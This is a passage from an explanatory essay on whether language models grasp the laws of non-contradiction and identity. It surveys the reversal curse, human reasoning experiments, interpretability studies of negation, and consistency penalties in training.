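Training on text gives some reason to expect a model's answers to conflict between conversations. Suppose half the texts in a collection say that a certain door is locked and half say that it is not, but 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones say it is locked. A perfect predictor of these texts should give "locked" a probability of 0.6 after a formal prompt and 0.4 after an informal one. Within either style, the probabilities of "locked" and "not locked" add up to 1. But if a user asks formally whether the door is locked and informally whether it is not, both answers are 0.6, and they add up to 1.2. Dragonevskiy proves a general version of this and points out that more data would not help, because the predictor is already right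 about the texts, even though the user's style has nothing to do with whether the door is locked.

### Renaming, paraphrase and reversal

The law of identity is harder to test by asking about it directly, since almost any system will answer that a door is identical to itself. A better test is to ask about the same object under two names. If "the front door" and "door 1" are the same door, the system should give the same answer when asked whether each is locked. This test requires slightly more than a = a, because it also relies on the principle that if a = b, whatever is true of a is true of b.

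Paraphrase is a related test, because it changes the words but not the claim. In Gu and Chen's study, models stayed correct on 94% to 99.7% of families when the only change was a rewording such as the passive voice. They evidently recognise the same yes-or-no question well when the rewording is simple. Probabilities are less stable, as the difference between Jev's two wordings shows.

Identity is also symmetric, so if a = b, then b = a. This follows from the same principles, since a = b lets us replace the first a in a = a with b. The model in the earlier example, which can name a celebrity's mother but cannot say whose mother that woman is, seems to violate this symmetry. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023 and described it as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A".

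*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this description is a little misleading. Not every "is" expresses identity, so "Paris is beautiful" does not imply "beautiful is Paris". The curse also affects relations other than identity. For example, a model should learn from "lions are more dangerous than foxes" that foxes are less dangerous than lions.

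The reversal curse still affects models that learn facts by ordinary next-token training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, taught small models invented facts, such as the name of a fictional film's director. They showed most facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relation was reversible, but showed the test facts in only one. Ordinary training produced almost no correct reversals. Training the models to reconstruct hidden words raised accuracy on facts about fictional celebrities to 45% for Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, and to 86% for a large version of BERT. Accuracy fell back to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

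Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably store a fact and its reverse separately. They found that the models' internal activations for the two were far apart. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise when two stored facts were reversals of each other. For Gemma, the probe could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts, though the researchers allow that a simple probe could have missed a more complicated link.

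*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for the reversal curse in models that predict text from left to right. The results above come from small models, so they show that the curse still occurs but not how often users of the largest models would encounter it.

I doubt that the reversal curse shows a failure to grasp identity. Someone with a phone book can easily look up Anna's number but would struggle to find the owner of a given number, even though they understand that the two go together. Models can reverse such facts when they are in the prompt, so their difficulty also seems to lie in retrieving the fact.

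A correct reversal doesn't by itself show that a model knows which relations are symmetric. In experiments by Kassner and colleagues, BERT correctly completed 98.4% of new facts about symmetric relations, such as being married. But it also treated nearly every other relation as symmetric, which is like concluding from "Anna locked the door" that the door locked Anna. Even after training on examples of relations that do not reverse, it treated about 85% of new cases as reversible.

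### No grasp, or a grasp that performance obscures?

The models may fail in these cases because they do not grasp non-contradiction and excluded middle at all, and merely produce answers that usually comply with them. Or they may grasp both laws but fail to apply them in some conditions, as a person who can add may still get a long sum wrong.

The failures are systematic, which supports the first explanation. The law of non-contradiction applies even when questions are asked in separate conversations, and a phone's charge has no bearing on a stock. GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated the same answers, whereas a person's slips tend to vary. GPT-5 did almost perfectly when it had its earlier answers in context and only needed to subtract from 100.

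GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when it had to answer both questions together, although the prompt did not tell it that the answers should add up to 1. This is the best evidence for a hidden competence, because Nora, the imagined reasoner who sees nothing wrong with accepting both "locked" and "not locked", could write 0.9 and 0.8 next to each other and be satisfied. GPT-5.4 also improved from 50% to 94% on nested negation without anyone teaching it anything new about "not".

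Some evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that models that answer questions about negation wrongly can still contain components that process the negation correctly, and that later parts of the network tend to use a shortcut instead. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to estimate how strongly 12 models supported various statements. The median correction needed to make these estimates coherent was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. However, the researchers had trained the probes on statements labelled true, false or neither, so some of the coherence may come from the probes. Because of the "neither" category, the probabilities of true and false also need not add up to 1, so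 the study does not directly test excluded middle.

The second explanation can be used to excuse any failure. To make it testable, researchers have to specify in advance what is getting in the way, then remove that obstacle without giving away the answer. Asking both questions together only partly meets this standard, because texts are full of percentages that add up to 100, and a model could have learned to complete such pairs without grasping why they must. A harder test would put the complement among unrelated questions and describe it without "not", so that the model had to make the connection without a cue.

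Extended reasoning seems to change how a model answers, for better or worse, as well as giving it more time, so it is not a clean test of what the model grasps either. It reduced GPT-5.4's score on "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, which should not have happened if it only gave the model time to use what it already grasped.

The present evidence makes it hard to maintain that the strongest models are like Nora. They nearly always give opposite verdicts on a simple statement and its negation, and they can usually untangle several negations if they reason first. Conflicts between separate conversations are harder to explain away. A model would not need to remember its earlier answers about the door to be consistent with them if all its answers depended on a single estimate. A thermometer has no memory, but it doesn't show a room as both above and below 20 degrees, because every reading depends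 on the same temperature. The wording of each question evidently influences the incoherent models' answers, even when it has no bearing on what they are estimating.

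## How consistent are people?

People contradict themselves too, and others don't usually conclude that they don't understand the word "not". Whether a machine's contradictions are evidence that it doesn't grasp the law of non-contradiction therefore depends partly on how often people make similar mistakes and what kinds they make.

### Wason's four cards

In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and asks which cards to turn over to check this.

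Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so those are the cards to turn over. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students who tried the task got it right, while 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only A. Wason later used explanations and examples to warn participants against reading the rule backwards, but very few answered correctly even then, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

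One explanation is confirmation bias, which leads people to look for evidence that supports the rule. Another is matching bias, which *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) describes as ignoring negation and picking whatever the rule mentions. Adding a "not" to the rule can distinguish the two. If the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 4 on the other", the correct cards are A and 4, so a person who merely matches will answer correctly without reasoning any better.

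People do better when a rule is about what is allowed. If everyone in a server room must wear a badge, a guard will check the people in the room and the people without badges. These correspond to the A and the 7, so someone who fails with the cards may still be able to look for violations of a rule.

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater doubt that choosing the 4 is irrational. As *From is to ought, and back* explains, the standard analysis assumes that the rule covers only the four cards and that one exception makes it false. Oaksford and Chater read "if vowel, then even number" as a claim about how probable an even number is, given a vowel. On such a reading, the 4 can be worth turning over. For example, a locksmith who suspects that a rare brand of lock jams in frost would learn more by checking the brand of the jammed locks than that of thousands of working ones.

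### Believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives a pair of arguments that go roughly like this:

- No addictive products are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive products are not cigarettes.
- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive products are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

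People often accept the first argument and usually reject the second, but both have the same invalid form. If the only addictive products were expensive cigarettes, the first argument's premises could be true while its conclusion was false.

*Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* used six arguments of this general kind and told participants to consider only the information given. They were right 99% of the time when belief agreed with logic and 55% when it didn't. An earlier study found 97% and 43%. Since the answers were "yes" or "no", people did about as well as they would have by guessing when belief and logic conflicted.

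*When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that those averages may combine people who answer by validity with people who answer by belief, so they don't show that everyone was guessing. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes several other theories, including one in which people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones. On that theory, few people would look for the counterexample, a world in which every addictive product is a cigarette, because they already agree that some aren't. They might still be able to find it if they looked.

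### Contradiction and culture

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), Peng and Nisbett argued that Chinese people tend to look for some truth in both of two conflicting claims, while Americans decide which is right. In one of their five studies, 102 students in Michigan and 136 in Beijing rated research findings from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 9 (strongly believe). The findings came in pairs. In one pair, for instance, one finding linked smoking to being thin and the other suggested no such link. Some students read only one finding from each pair and others read both.

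After reading both findings, the Americans believed the more plausible one more strongly than Americans who had read it alone. The Chinese students believed it less strongly, and the less plausible one more strongly, than Chinese students who had read only one finding. Peng and Nisbett considered both patterns mistaken, since evidence against a claim shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

But they also acknowledged that the paired findings "were not true contradictions", because both could be partly true. Another of their studies has a similar problem, because people who find a proof by contradiction less persuasive than another argument don't necessarily accept the contradiction. The study asked 66 graduate students to choose between arguments against Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. One was Galileo's proof by contradiction. If Aristotle were right, a heavy object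 resting on a light one should fall faster than the heavy object alone, because together they weigh more, but also slower, because the light one acts as a brake. The other argument was that Aristotle had ignored surroundings such as the wind. Across this topic and a pair of arguments for God's existence, Chinese students scored 2.22 out of 4 for preferring the "dialectical" arguments over the logical ones, and Americans scored 1.56.

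Later researchers disagree about whether the cultural difference exists. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010) concluded that many studies had replicated the core finding. *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015) reported three experiments in which Eastern and Western participants behaved similarly. Setionago (2026), in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*, described a meta-analysis of 139 studies with 23,629 participants, in which South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong scored highest on a questionnaire measuring how far people see themselves as contradictory and changeable. Someone who is outgoing at work and shy at parties can describe themselves as both without breaking the law of non-contradiction, so even a large difference in scores is weak evidence about whether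 people follow the law.

### "Near and not near"

The philosopher David Ripley came much closer to testing the law in *Contradictions at the borders* (2011). He showed 149 students seven pairs of shapes, with the circle far from the square in the first pair and touching it in the last. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). One of the sentences was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square."

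More than half the students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7. In the most common pattern, from 76 students, agreement was highest somewhere in the middle and lower towards the ends. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as the law of non-contradiction seems to require. No pair averaged more than 4.1, because students disagreed about which pair was the borderline case.

Perhaps the students changed their standard of nearness partway through the sentence. Ripley included a version that uses the word only once, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", and found no significant difference in the highest ratings students gave. This rules out a simple change of meaning between two uses of the word, but people may still judge the two halves separately and shift their standard in between, which Ripley considered one of the more plausible explanations. Random error wouldn't produce the same hump in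 so many students. Ripley has also defended the dialetheist view that the circle in a borderline case really is both near and not near.

Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5′4″ to 6′6″ tall. For each man, the students marked statements such as "#2 is tall", "#2 is not tall" and "#2 is tall and not tall" as true or false, or chose "can't tell". For the 5′11″ man, 44.7% of students marked "tall" as false and 67.1% marked "not tall" as false. These are 34 and 51 students, which add up to 85, so at least nine of the 76 must have marked both statements as false. Ripley notes that Alxatib and Pelletier also found agreement with apparent contradictions about borderline cases.

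For the 6′6″ man, by contrast, 98.7% of the students marked "tall" as true and all of them marked "not tall" as false. These students are unlike Nora, the imagined reasoner who accepts that an ordinary door is both "locked" and "not locked." It would be unfair to penalize a language model for accepting that a 5′11″ man is "tall and not tall."

### Reasoning before definitions

Infants who can't yet talk can reason by elimination. In the four experiments of *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, they identified a hidden object by ruling out the alternative. They used this conclusion to judge whether a person's action fitted what they knew about that person and, in the last experiment, to learn what a person preferred. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years used the same strategy to learn new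 words, learn facts about a person and find the winner of a race. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* cites evidence that great apes, baboons and grey parrots also have some understanding of this kind of logic.

Elimination may not require the concept "not", since an infant might keep two possibilities in mind and drop one without representing it as false. Even so, the infant draws the right conclusion without being able to state any rule.

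Wason's students show the opposite combination, since most still chose the wrong cards after hearing an explanation. Psychologists use the term "double dissociation" when each of two abilities can occur without the other. This one is imperfect because the two groups were tested on different rules, with the infants eliminating alternatives and the students reasoning about "if". Still, these results weaken the assumption, behind many exams, that people who can define a concept can also use it.

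### How much consistency is possible?

No finite reasoner can check everything it believes for consistency. A truth table has two rows for one statement, four for two and 2ⁿ for n independent statements. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used the example of 138 statements, which is far fewer than a person believes. The table for them has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked a billion billion rows per second would need about 11 million billion years, roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe.

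Inconsistencies can often be found without the table. If two of the 138 statements are "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked", they contradict each other, and the rest need not be checked. But computer scientists know of no method that is guaranteed to be fast for every set of statements. Such a method exists only if two classes of problems, P and NP, are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists whether they are the same among the important open problems in the field.

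Cherniak (1983) proposed a theory of minimal rationality that takes the structure of human memory into account, in place of the ideal rationality philosophers had usually assumed. A caretaker might believe that the spare key fits only the front door, but also remember opening the cellar with it last winter. If he never thinks of both at once, he may not notice the conflict for years.

This excuse has limits. *The Universality of Logic* argues against Cherniak that all rational creatures share some logical abilities, so no account of a rational creature can treat those abilities as too difficult for it. One plausible candidate, which the caretaker has and Nora lacks, is the ability to recognise that "locked" and "not locked" conflict when they are side by side.

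The same limits apply to a language model, which can't be expected to find every contradiction in a long set of formulas. But the size of the truth table doesn't explain why a model gives incompatible probabilities to a statement and its negation, since that table has only two rows. The caretaker's excuse fits better, because a model that answers in separate conversations also never sees the two statements together.

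### Do human lapses excuse machine errors?

Defenders of AI understanding can argue that people who choose the 4 or accept the argument about cigarettes still understand "if" and "not", so similar mistakes don't show that a model lacks understanding. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single contradiction as proof, but it gives no positive reason to think that the model understands anything.

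Critics answer that an exam designed for people can miss a model's misunderstandings, because human errors come in a few predictable kinds and machine errors don't. The argument about potemkin understanding is one example.

On the classic tasks, however, models' errors follow patterns, some of which also appear in people. Abe and colleagues gave language models a new set of Wason problems. Like people, the models reasoned better about rules of permission and obligation, and their errors resembled matching bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, the models scored 10.8 percentage points higher when logic agreed with intuition. For the people in the pain study, the gap was 44 points, though the two studies used different questions. Belief bias was smaller in models that reasoned better,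 and the best models judged validity correctly 99.6% of the time.

In the same study, the top models scored 52%, no better than chance, on whether their answers tracked the plausibility of a conclusion, which the study calls natural language understanding. If believable conclusions are valid about half the time, a reasoner who correctly ignores believability will also score about 50%, so the score is not necessarily a weakness.

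People and models may also make similar errors for different reasons. Wason's task and its solution are in many textbooks, so a model could have memorised the answer, and it could have learned human-like mistakes from text written by people who made them. Both the high scores and the human-like errors are therefore weaker evidence of how the model reasons than they would be for someone who had never seen the task.

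Other machine errors follow patterns that are not obviously human. GPT-5.4 overuses "cannot be determined", and a remark about a phone's battery affects another model's answers. People get distracted too, but without human results on the same questions, it is impossible to say whether they would do better.

The critics' reply is more convincing if it rests on how well the errors can be explained rather than on how many kinds there are. Ripley suggests comparing theories of what speakers know by the extra assumptions each needs to explain their answers. A theory is better if its account of what interfered is natural and independently supported rather than strange. Belief bias has a natural account, because people who already agree with a conclusion have little reason to look for a counterexample. Nobody has yet offered an equally good account of why a phone battery should interfere with a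 model's grasp of negation.

Correcting a mistake provides another test. An experimenter could tell a person who chose A and 4 that the 7 might have a vowel on its back, then present a new rule with different symbols. Someone whose mistake was only a lapse should now choose correctly. The same test would work for a model if the experimenter also objected to correct answers. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer after every objection would seem to have understood the good ones.

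## What happens inside a model when it meets negation or contradiction?

A correct answer does not show how the model produced it, even if the model keeps that answer when someone objects. If a model's parameters are public, researchers can record the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. They can also change those numbers and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a network and changing it

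A transformer's activations are the lists of numbers that its layers update. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers and a list of 2,560 numbers for each token. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, for example from "not" to "locked", and artificial neurons then transform each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

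A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability, such as the probability that the text contains a contradiction. If the probe works on texts outside its training data, the activations contain information about contradiction. This does not show that the model uses the information, because a probe can detect patterns that have no effect on the model's output.

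Researchers can test which parts of a network affect how it handles negation by altering them and checking whether its answers change. In ablation, they disable a component, often by replacing its output with an average. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts, such as "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked", and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If this reverses the model's answer, those activations affect it. Researchers should also alter randomly chosen components for comparison, because damaging almost any part of a network may make its answers worse.

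### A signal for incoherence in Gemma 3

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used probes to look for contradiction in Gemma 3 4B. (Lee later renamed the paper *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*, but the results here come from the version with the first title.) Lee started from 17 philosophical cases, such as an object that is "entirely red and not red at the same time and in the same respect". Each case had three rewordings and a coherent control, which for this example was an object that is red on one side and not red on the other. The model had to label each of the 85 texts as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined.

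Gemma chose the expected label for 47 of the 85 texts, or 55.3%. It called 58 of the texts paradoxes, including 12 of the 24 direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. Treating the three labels other than "coherent" as one raises its accuracy to 82.4%, but a program that never answered "coherent" would score 80%. Gemma rejected nearly all the incoherent texts but also 10 of the 17 coherent ones, so its answers are poor evidence that it can recognise a contradiction.

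The model's activations separated coherent texts from the rest better than its answers did. Lee trained a separate probe at each depth to make this distinction and tested it only on cases that did not appear in its training data in any wording. Lee scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing would score 0.50. The score was 0.50 at the input, 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18. The input score is unsurprising because Lee read the activations at the last token of the prompt, and before the first layer these contain no information about the preceding words. Classifiers that used only the words, short strings of letters or the length of the text scored between 0.49 and 0.54, so simple differences in wording do not explain the result.

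More seriously, every coherent text was a control, and every other text was a philosophical case or a rewording of one, so a probe could do well by detecting resemblance to a famous puzzle without detecting incoherence. Lee acknowledges this confound, along with the small number of cases and the use of a single model, prompt template and position. Some of the labels are also debatable. The Ship of Theseus, for instance, raises a question about identity rather than describing something impossible.

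Another probe predicted Gemma's own verdict on whether a text was coherent, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 at layer 17. The verdict might depend on the signal for incoherence, which peaks one layer later. But Gemma called only 12 texts coherent, which makes the estimate unstable, and Lee did not intervene on the activations. Lee concludes that the probes establish "accessibility, not use". A follow-up could remove the signal and check whether Gemma stops rejecting contradictions but still answers other questions normally. It would also need coherent texts that are as puzzling as the contradictions. If the signal passed these tests, it would be a candidate for the internal state that the taking condition requires, which represents a conflict and helps produce the answer.

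### When "not" registers but the answer stays the same

Zhou and colleagues did intervene in their May 2026 study, in which six models completed sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without the negation. For each pair of sentences, the researchers compared two candidate answers, one correct with the negation and one correct without it.

They measured both accuracy and sensitivity. Sensitivity is how often adding "not" shifts a model's preference in the right direction, even if the shift is too small to change the answer. As an invented example, suppose that after "An animal that can fly is a", a model gives "bird" a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.01. After "An animal that cannot fly is a", it gives "bird" 0.30 and "dog" 0.10. The model is sensitive to the negation, since the ratio of "bird" to "dog" has fallen from 60 to 3, but it still answers "bird". The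 ratio would have to fall below 1 for it to answer "dog".

| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not", later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
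| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The last column suggests an explanation other than guessing for accuracy near 50%. Some attention heads in the middle and later layers promote words associated with the topic, such as "bird" after any mention of flying. Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting each token draw only on itself and the uninformative first token. The models then answered more of the negated questions correctly, so the disabled heads had been pushing them toward wrong answers. Saved copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of training also fit this explanation. Its accuracy with "not" first fell sharply and then partly recovered, as one would expect if early training had led it to disregard "not".

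The reported improvement is the best from any starting layer, and even then about a third of the answers were wrong. Sensitivity is also an easy test to pass, since any shift in the right direction counts.

Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 and Mistral handle "not" when they get it right. Attention first carries information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the phrase's activations whether it was negated. Around layer 14, attention heads pass a combined signal to the end of the sentence, and this signal promotes words that fit the negated phrase. For "not a gas" it promotes "solid", and for "not near the ocean" it promotes "inland". Another language model found such words among the ten most promoted in at least one layer for over 80% of the examples, and words related to the negated phrase among the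 most suppressed for just over 30%. The researchers conclude that the models mainly build a representation of "not a gas" and only secondarily suppress "gas".

But "solid" is a contrary of "gas", not its negation, because a liquid is neither. The task encourages contraries as answers because completing the sentence requires naming something. A model could therefore do well by learning pairs of opposites, without having the concept of a statement that is true exactly when another is not.

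### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

In an October 2026 study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, researchers at Seoul National University asked eight models questions and then negated versions of those questions. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

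"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and some people would assume the "not" was a slip. The researchers checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but a model may still respond as if the "not" were a mistake. These rates are also compatible with some models' near-perfect scores on yes-or-no questions about a plain negation, because an open-ended question requires the model to come up with an answer instead of judging a statement.

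A model that knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to exclude Madrid, yet the models repeated themselves *more* often when they were more confident of the original answer. To find out why, the researchers examined four models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B. When it successfully answers "Paris", the process is roughly this:

1. In layers 8 to 11, attention carries information about "not" to the words "the capital of". Hardly any goes directly to the end of the prompt.
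2. In layers 22 to 25, information from those words reaches the last token, where the model forms its answer. Negation changes the activations there in much the same direction whatever the question is about. When the researchers subtracted the average change, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases.
3. Heads that look back at "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" now pay less attention to it. For one such head, the share of attention fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
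4. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports the names of cities in general.
5. Certain neurons promote a favourite within the category, such as "Paris".

The model's favourite answer is much the same whatever answer the question excludes. If the favourite is "Paris", the method works for "What is not the capital of Spain?" but is likely to fail for "What is not the capital of France?" The overall results fit this, with Gemma changing its answer in 53.2% of cases when its favourite was not the excluded answer, but in only 34.2% when it was.

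When the model fails, the same parts respond, but too weakly. The share of attention in the head from step 3 fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the change in the selected neurons reduced repetition among the failed cases from 100% to 58.6%, so those neurons affect the answer, but the remaining failures suggest that other components matter too.

The researchers contrast this process with human negation. According to earlier psychology experiments, people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. The researchers did not test this by giving people the same questions.

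### Training the suppression to be stronger

The same researchers tried to repair the weakness with a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It exaggerates the effect that "not" already has on the model's scores, then trains the model to produce the exaggerated scores. For each possible answer, the target is

target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score),

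where β is at least 1. Suppose that the original question gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" 6, and that the negated question gives them 8 and 7. "Madrid" is still ahead. If β is 2, the targets are 10 + 2 × (−2) = 6 for "Madrid" and 6 + 2 × 1 = 8 for "Paris". The method chooses the smallest β that puts another answer far enough ahead, and it requires a larger lead when the model was more confident of its original answer. A second term in the objective penalises changes to the answers to ordinary questions.

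After training on one set of questions, Gemma 3 12B went from changing its answer in 58.1% of new cases from that set to changing it in 96.6%. In cases from five other sets, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed almost the same.

Standard training methods achieved similar or higher rates of change, but with side effects. Training on example answers made the model keep offering the same few alternatives. When the answer to be excluded was its favourite, it changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2%. Two other methods taught the model to avoid the original answer so indiscriminately that around half of the new answers were of the wrong kind.

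ALiT raised the 34.2% only to 40.2%, so the original weakness remained. The 40.2% figure may not be reliable, because the paper gives 67.1% for the remaining cases and no mixture of the two could average 85%. In any case, ALiT strengthens the existing process of suppressing one answer and promoting another, but does not teach the model to work out what "not" excludes.

### Circuits for logical inference

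Other researchers have looked for circuits, small groups of components that together do a particular job. In *A Implies B* (2024), researchers at Purdue University and Google gave models problems such as "A or B implies C, and D implies E. A is true, B is false and D is true. Is C true?"

In Gemma 2 9B, researchers found 13 attention heads that work in four groups. Some find the rule about C, some move that information to the position where the answer begins, some look up the facts about A and B, and some select the fact that determines the answer. To test whether these heads were enough, the researchers ran them normally while fixing all other heads to their activations on a different question. The 13 heads alone restored 94% of the model's normal preference for the correct first step. Removing any of the four groups eliminated most of the effect.

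This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, but the task is narrow. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B only the "or" version because it did worse on "and". They found that small networks trained specifically on these problems were almost always right but did not separate the steps as cleanly. Two systems can therefore make the same inferences by different internal methods.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied 11 logical rules, including non-contradiction and excluded middle. A typical question states that A is false and asks for the truth value of "A and not A". The models had to answer without writing out any working. Two Qwen3 models answered 48% to 64% of the non-contradiction questions correctly, depending on the model and the order of the prompt, while guessing would get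 about half right. On excluded middle they scored between 51% and 99%. A tendency to answer "true" might explain part of the difference, since "A and not A" is always false and "A or not A" is always true.

Chen and colleagues found that when the four models they studied answered correctly, the models processed the facts mainly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. The order was the same when the researchers put the expression before the facts. But they analysed only correct answers and did not separate the mechanisms by logical rule, so their results do not show how a model handles non-contradiction in particular.

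The law of non-contradiction is also awkward to study by patching. Researchers usually change a fact so that the correct answer changes, then look for the activations that account for the change. But "A and not A" is false whether A is true or false, so for the simplest questions about the law, Chen and colleagues had to change the expression instead.

In a different intervention, researchers could patch the network so that the first A in "A and not A" has the value true and the second has the value false. A model that calculates the answer from the two values should now answer "true", because both halves are true, whereas a model that recognises the form of the expression should still answer "false".

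### A general rule or local tricks?

A general rule for "not" would work for any statement, even one with invented words, and would exclude exactly what the statement claims. Narrower shortcuts would work only where the model had learned a suitable opposite or had an alternative it usually produces.

Some evidence suggests that models process negation in a general way. In Gemma 3 12B, negation shifts the activations in a similar direction across questions about different subjects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies attention heads in two other models that contribute to negation tasks. Inserting these heads' average output on such tasks into a new prompt makes the correct answer more probable. The average would be unlikely to help if each head's output were useful only for the sentence that produced it.

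However, a model can have a general signal that a "not" is present without having a rule for what to do about it. In Gemma 3 12B, the signal is general, but the steps that follow rely on favoured answers and can fail when those answers are wrong.

Research on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, also shows that finding the parts of a model that respond to "not" doesn't establish that it grasps negation. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces the model's sensitivity to negation to a handful of attention heads, with the strongest effects around layers 4 and 5. But *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* reports that the smallest GPT-2 scored near chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present, regardless of their arrangement. The paper also reports tests of the much larger Gemma 2 27B with invented words, which make it easier to distinguish a rule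 from familiar associations.

Researchers could directly test the account of how the model answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" by replacing its activations for "Spain" with those for "France" while it processes the question. If the model identifies the capital and then excludes it, "Madrid" should become an acceptable answer and "Paris" should not. If it merely promotes a default answer, it may still answer "Paris".

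Double negation is another good test, because a general rule for negation must cancel out when applied twice. In "it is not the case that the door is not locked", disabling the processing of either "not" should reverse the model's answer about whether the door is locked, while disabling both should leave it unchanged. A mechanism that only pushes the model away from "locked" would fail, because applying it twice would not return the model to "locked".

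Neither experiment would show that the model treats a statement and its negation as incompatible when they come up in separate conversations. To test that, researchers would have to find an internal estimate of the probability that the door is locked, and raise it. If both answers depend on that estimate, "the door is locked" should become more probable and "the door is not locked" less probable by the same amount. If only one probability changes, the model has a separate estimate for each statement.

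## How does training penalise inconsistent answers?

Developers can use a consistency penalty to make a model's answers about "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" compatible, even if the model has separate estimates for the two statements. The penalty changes the model's parameters in the same way as the rest of the loss.

### How a loss changes the weights

For each of the network's parameters, or weights, the training program calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed the same. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so w becomes w − η × slope, where the learning rate η scales the step.

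Let a be the probability that the model answers "yes" to "is it true that the door is locked?" and b the probability that it answers "yes" to "is it true that the door is not locked?" The two should add up to 1, so a natural penalty is

(a + b − 1)².

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the penalty is 0.49, and it rises at a rate of 2(a + b − 1) = 1.4 as either answer rises. Suppose raising one weight by a tiny amount raises a by 0.1 times that amount and b by 0.5 times that amount. The slope of the penalty for this weight is then 1.4 × 0.1 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.84. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program lowers the weight by 0.084. This lowers a to about 0.89, b to about 0.76 and the penalty to about 0.42.

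The program adjusts all the other weights in the same step. Those weights also affect the model's answers about other doors and other subjects, so training on some pairs of questions can improve or worsen its answers to others.

### Two penalties for one contradiction

The second penalty is the semantic loss. Suppose the model picks each answer at random, in separate conversations, with probabilities a and b of "yes". Its answers are consistent if exactly one of them is "yes", which has probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this:

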